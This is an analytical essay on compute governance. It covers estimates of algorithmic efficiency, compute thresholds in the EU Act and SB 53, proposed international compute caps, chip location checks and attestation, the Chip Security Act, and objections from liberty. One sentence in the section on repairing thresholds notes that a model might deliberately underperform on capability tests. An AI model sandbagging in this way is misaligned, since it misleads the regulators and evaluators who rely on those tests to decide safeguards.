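Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a capability that first took C0 will take, after t years:

C(t) = C0 ÷ g^t

The time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is 1 ÷ log10(g) years. With g = 3, that is 2.1 years.

The usual historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts, they compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor g of about 2.7 each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a tenfold fall would take between 1.2 and 4 years.

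Later estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement to efficiency. Their central estimate is 6, with a range of 1 to 50 because one of the three families implied much faster progress than the other two. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute.

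*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a lower figure, 2.1, by instead reconstructing the history of efficiency from experiments on individual methods.

| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
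| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figures cover the main training run, while Ho's guess of 10 includes later training. MIRI's figure is based on models trained with record-low compute, some of which may have learned from the outputs of larger models. Regulators still have reason to take that figure seriously, because a model that needs little compute can fall below a compute threshold however its developer made it.

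### Why no single rate holds

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the efficiency gain depends on how much compute a developer has. They removed one improvement at a time from small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute training took. Most improvements saved little. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a better level.

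That advantage grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 budgets, and a better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer working with 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps twentyfold over the same decade, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the large scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged this kind of scale effect negligible. The newer result is based on experiments, but the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

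The scale dependence of efficiency gains gives little reason to expect a slower fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, because both are large budgets. It matters more for the concern in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a dangerous model might one day need only a single consumer chip. One H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak performs about 10^22 operations. If the compute needed for a capability kept falling threefold each year (g = 3), one that took 10^26 FLOP would be trainable on that chip in a year's run after about eight years. At g = 10, this would take about four years. If gains are smaller at smaller scales, it would take longer.

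That delay may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that need little of it, as Hwang warned in 2018. But Epoch AI's survey of past advances, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

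### Who benefits from efficiency

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that more efficient training methods let more people reach a known capability, but also let the largest developers get more from their much larger budgets. New capabilities therefore still tend to appear first in the biggest training runs, so a government that watches those runs gets some warning before others catch up.

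The length of that warning can be estimated for a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget. Falling chip prices let it buy about 1.39 times as much compute each year for the same money, and algorithmic progress makes each unit of compute g times as effective each year. The smaller developer therefore reaches the leader's present capability after ln(100) ÷ ln(1.39 × g) years. That is 4.3 years using Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 for g, or 21 months using Anson Ho's estimate of 10.

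The argument does not address what happens after the warning period ends. Being two years behind matters a great deal in competition between companies, but a two-year delay before more people can build a model that helps someone make a pathogen matters only if governments use the time to build defences, such as better screening of DNA orders. The warning also depends on the leading developers recognising a danger and reporting it.

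### Capability added after pretraining

Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, the long first run on general data. Later training usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. That advice is now outdated because developers use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 this way at the scale of pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The EU and Californian definitions count reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot escape them by moving compute there from pretraining.

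Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", is harder to deal with. The student gets much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The EU Act's recitals add the compute used to generate synthetic data to the student's total, but running a teacher usually takes far less compute than training it did. A student below 10^25 FLOP could still count as a systemic-risk model based on its benchmark results, as the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, but someone would have to run the benchmarks first.

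Inference scaling needs no extra training. The user lets a model reason for longer, or samples many answers and keeps the best. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised the problem this creates for compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length. A model could therefore match another's ability with a hundredth of the training compute.

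The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two uses of extra inference compute in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers use it to serve customers, top performance stays too expensive for most people. If they use it internally to produce better training data for the next model, capability could rise quickly without outsiders noticing.

Ansari examined the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. Neither does SB 53, which counts compute from the original training run and later modifications. A model can therefore be much more capable for a customer with a large inference budget than it was in its developer's tests, without triggering a new duty under any threshold.

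### Small models with a narrow purpose

Compute thresholds work worst for biological models. Heim and Koessler note that AlphaFold 2's small training run is typical of specialised biological tools. The abilities of these tools depend more on data quality than on compute, and researchers have not established scaling laws for them. The American threshold of 10^23 was an attempt to allow for this. Hooker notes that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing any riskier than its predecessors. A lower threshold would also have covered many university groups. It makes more sense to judge these tools by their training data and abilities. Neither American threshold now covers them, because the order has been revoked and SB 53 starts at 10^26, far more compute than they use.

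### Repairing the trigger

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that one group of researchers recommends raising it to 10^26, which would keep attention on the few developers at the frontier. *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds must fall as efficiency improves. This would keep a given capability under supervision, but the burden would grow rapidly. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after three years, bringing in many small developers.

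A relative threshold suits the first purpose better than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could realistically examine. But the threshold would rise each year as the largest run grew, so the rule would exempt some models that are as capable as ones it used to cover.

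Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does. But Heim and Koessler would not use them as the first trigger, because they are expensive and can more easily show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. They also require a model that is at least partly trained, and by then the developer should already have protected its weights. Developers can choose tests that make their models look safer, and a model might deliberately underperform. Tests belong at the second stage, where they can be used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

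Ball would drop the focus on individual models. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball argued that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, though cost already gives them a strong one. In 2025, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing the heaviest duties on companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development. This rule would cover everything a company does, including reinforcement learning, inference and models it never releases, and the company could not avoid it by splitting one training run into several. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test, but revenue is a weaker measure because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would fall below the threshold.

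A company-based rule would still miss a small developer that distils a dangerous model from the outputs of another developer's model, and no trigger based on compute, revenue or spending will reliably catch this in advance. A regulator would have to test widely used small models after release and be able to designate individual ones for oversight, as the European Commission already can.

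## Could limits on compute be verified and enforced, and who would hold that power?

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute, whereas a training compute threshold only imposes duties on developers that exceed it. Governments that agreed on a cap could probably verify it for the largest training runs, because inspectors can enter known data centres and cut the power if necessary. A low cap is much harder to enforce, since small sites are hard to find and the chip features that might make up for that do not exist yet. A low cap also gives the enforcing authority power over more people who pose no danger.

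### What the proposed caps would forbid

No government has adopted a compute cap, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap. The strictest is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They want to stop progress in AI algorithms and hardware so that safety research can catch up, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would let governments halt large-scale training. Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Anthony Aguirre (2025) also want to prevent superintelligence, but would allow much larger training runs under licence.

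| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP, or clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

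The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would forbid anyone to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is about fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, so it would allow models of that size and stop growth in training compute only some years later. In Miotti's proposal, the limit on clusters matters more than the limit on training runs, because a cluster of the maximum size, working at 40% of its peak, would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

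Scher's registration rule works in a similar way. Its threshold is sixteen H100s, which fill two standard servers. Running at 40% of peak, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP but five years to reach the banned 10^24, so nobody could break the ban quickly with a single unregistered cluster.

### Inspections and registries

Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-site inspection gets the top rating because it needs no new technology. It also has a precedent in arms control, where the United States and Russia agreed to as many as 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear sites. A chip registry, which inspectors could check against the chips they find, is rated one step lower.

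Inspections take a lot of labour and show only what is happening on the day. Software can supplement them by monitoring a cluster's power draw and network traffic. In data centres that cooperate, such software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their jobs. When there is doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and continuing to check that they stay off. This would make a cap enforceable inside any facility that inspectors know about and can enter.

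### Checking where a chip is

A registry goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip without reporting it. A location check would catch this. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time t sets a maximum distance d between the two:

d = ct ÷ 2

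Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner has registered the chip in Johor, just across the strait. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip there would take at least about 13 milliseconds to reply. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore show that the chip is not in Hainan. A slower reply would not show that the chip is in China, since network congestion may have caused the delay. The test is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border.

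A smuggler cannot fake a quick reply by placing another computer near the server, because that computer lacks the chip's key and has to fetch the signature from the chip. Stealing the key would require an attack on the hardware. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated in 2024 that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains secure hardware that could sign the replies, and Ansari expects software-based checks to be feasible soon. Location checks would help a government enforce export controls. For a compute cap, they would only help keep the chip registry accurate, because they don't show what a chip is computing.

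### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July the bill was due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed it along with two other chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than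 half a century.

The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters suggest. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, and on-site audits would count as one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text calls these audits "periodic" and does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner could remove evidence beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted wording supports the criticism. The department could choose location checks instead. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial, adds that chipmakers would have to report suspected diversion.

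Nvidia objected in 2025 that hackers could exploit any backdoor or kill switch built into a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would also weaken the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that checks based on response times protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This reply is convincing for a feature that only signs a random number, though any new firmware can contain mistakes. The objection is much stronger against a feature that can disable the chip, but location checks do not need that ability.

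Industry has also called the bill's tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. But on 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

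### Checking what a chip computes, and switching it off

To enforce a cap without an inspector in every building, a regulator would need evidence about the computation itself, which workload attestation would supply. A protected area of the chip records facts about a job, such as the total number of operations, and signs a statement that the operator cannot alter. The regulator learns whether the job stayed within the limit without seeing the model or its data. The H100 has such a protected area, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the technology did not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

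Inspectors could also use Shavit's weight snapshots to repeat parts of a declared training run and check whether they get the same result. They would need to do this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and nobody has yet developed a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure.

Expiring licences are the least ready for use. A chip would periodically need a new cryptographic licence, and one design cuts the chip to 1% of its performance when the licence runs out. Another design spreads 10,000 tiny locks across the chip, so a thief would have to disable them all. At 40,000 transistors each, the locks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

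Space on the chip is therefore not a major obstacle, but the time needed to introduce the features is. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and late 2034. Until then, owners would keep using today's chips, most of which cannot take the new features.

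### Verifying a treaty between rivals

A treaty between the United States and China would need stronger evidence than a domestic law, because each government could help its own companies cheat. It would also have to rely on chips that the other side might have designed. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip, are the least developed.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole scheme. The layers include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently of the others, a violation would escape all six only once in 64 times. In practice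 the failures would overlap, because inspectors and monitoring devices in declared data centres are useless against a secret one, which leaves mainly whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Ansari compares the right standard for chips to nuclear safeguards, where inspectors mostly need to be able to see that someone has interfered. The chips therefore do not have to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be too expensive. The state would do better to plant a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

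### Hardware that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as caps get lower, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. Satellite images reliably show data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling plants are conspicuous. In one sample, an image classifier identified every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

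A state that tries to hide a site might conceal more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out a secret facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, while one of 10^24 FLOP takes about 325, far too few to detect by satellite. Existing detection methods therefore give fair confidence that a cap of 10^27 FLOP is being followed, but very little for a cap of 10^24.

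Distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across separate sites, makes this worse. Rahman finds that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using any site large enough to require registration. Rahman works at MIRI, which favours a halt to frontier development, so this warning comes from someone who wants caps to work. The estimate relies on a simulation that goes well beyond the largest published experiments, and it is least certain at the top of the range.

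Rahman also rates the possible countermeasures, including the burden on people who are doing nothing wrong.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
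| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the two that would interfere with everyone's internet connection. Whistleblowing looks most promising against companies, because an operation with many sites needs many staff, and any of them might report it. The Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A similar reward for reporting illegal training runs would need no new hardware.

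The "low" ratings for registries and inspections are more debatable. A registry with location checks would keep a permanent record of who owns each AI chip and where it is, and thieves and foreign spies would want that record. Inspectors looking for sites of a few dozen chips would also enter ordinary offices on suspicion, and their suspicions would often be wrong.

### The objection from power and liberty

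Two critics argued against such powers in 2023, and Sastry and colleagues cite both. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance would concentrate AI in the hands of governments and a few companies, and that no one else could check how they used it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that worldwide controls would be unwise and would probably fail because many countries would not accept them.

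Howard's argument applies most directly to proposals that let licensed developers do what others may not, as Miotti's and Aguirre's do between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits, and they have an interest in rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Sastry and colleagues accept that corporations may try to capture the regulator in this way. A flat ban like Scher's gives incumbents less to lobby for. But unless it also covered existing models, companies that had already trained one above the limit would keep an advantage, because nobody else could legally train such a model.

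Expiring licences raise a harder problem, because whoever issues them can switch off other people's computers. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot disable a reactor remotely. A chip authority could remotely disable computers in hospitals, banks and armies that had come to depend on AI. The states that make the chips, led by the United States, would be best placed to hold that power, so countries without chip industries have good reason to refuse such a system. Hackers would also have a single system to attack instead of the thousands they have now.

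One remedy, which nobody has prototyped, is to require cryptographic signatures from several governments for large training runs, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. No single government could then act alone, but each could block a project that the others wanted. Sastry and colleagues say this would spread power but might also "concentrate enormous power" in the hands of each veto holder.

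Montana wrote the objection into law in its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which allows the state to restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where it has a compelling interest and tailors the restriction narrowly. The act does not bind the federal government, so it could not stop export controls or a treaty. A state cap that covered only a handful of enormous training runs might pass the act's test. A duty to register every small cluster would be harder to justify, because the state would have to show that it needed to reach so many harmless owners.

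### Whether the guardrails are enough

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, use compute controls only for harms that they must prevent in advance, review the rules at least once a year, and write legal safeguards into them.

Exempting small-scale computing is the best answer to the fear of surveillance. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and under 1% of the most advanced ones. Controls on data-centre AI chips would not affect phones, laptops or games consoles. But the estimate does little to answer Howard's worry about concentrated power, because those few chips run AI services for a large part of the world, and an authority can control a small number of chips more easily than a large one.

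Privacy technology could protect developers' secrets, but it similarly would not restrain the officials who write the rules. A chip might one day send a regulator a single bit showing that a job complied with the rules, and reveal nothing else. Restricting the rules to harms that governments must prevent in advance would not restrain these officials either if they also decide which harms qualify.

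Sastry and colleagues list public consultation, judicial review and independent inspectors within the regulator as legal safeguards against abuse of power. Existing controls already fall short of these, since the American rule on renting chips took effect two months before its consultation ended. The safeguards are weaker still across borders, because a company in Malaysia has little say over an American agency and has no international court to appeal to if its chip is disabled.

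### Closing the gaps means reaching smaller hardware

The exemption for small-scale computing also conflicts with enforcement. Sastry and colleagues had in mind checks on customers renting enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, and could promise that no university laboratory or start-up would be affected. But Scher's registration rule starts just above 16 H100s. At Rahman's price of $25,000 each, sixteen H100s cost $400,000, which many universities and start-ups can afford.

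Even that line would not hold for long. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow efficiency gains to 50% a year. After five years, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP would then take:

10^24 ÷ 1.5^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Sixteen H100s, which would not need to be registered, could do that in about eight months at 40% of peak performance. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a single H100 would need about four months. The authority would have to lower the limit again, towards individual chips and eventually gaming hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Or it could try to stop people from finding better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues intend. That would mean policing research and publication, which restricts liberty more directly than counting chips. The US government's failure to contain the RSA algorithm suggests it would also be harder to enforce.

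Sastry and colleagues would keep the exemption and accept that dangerous capabilities will become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute. They want society to use the large, governable clusters in the meantime to develop defences. Scher and colleagues would reject this approach because they doubt that any defence would work against a superintelligence.
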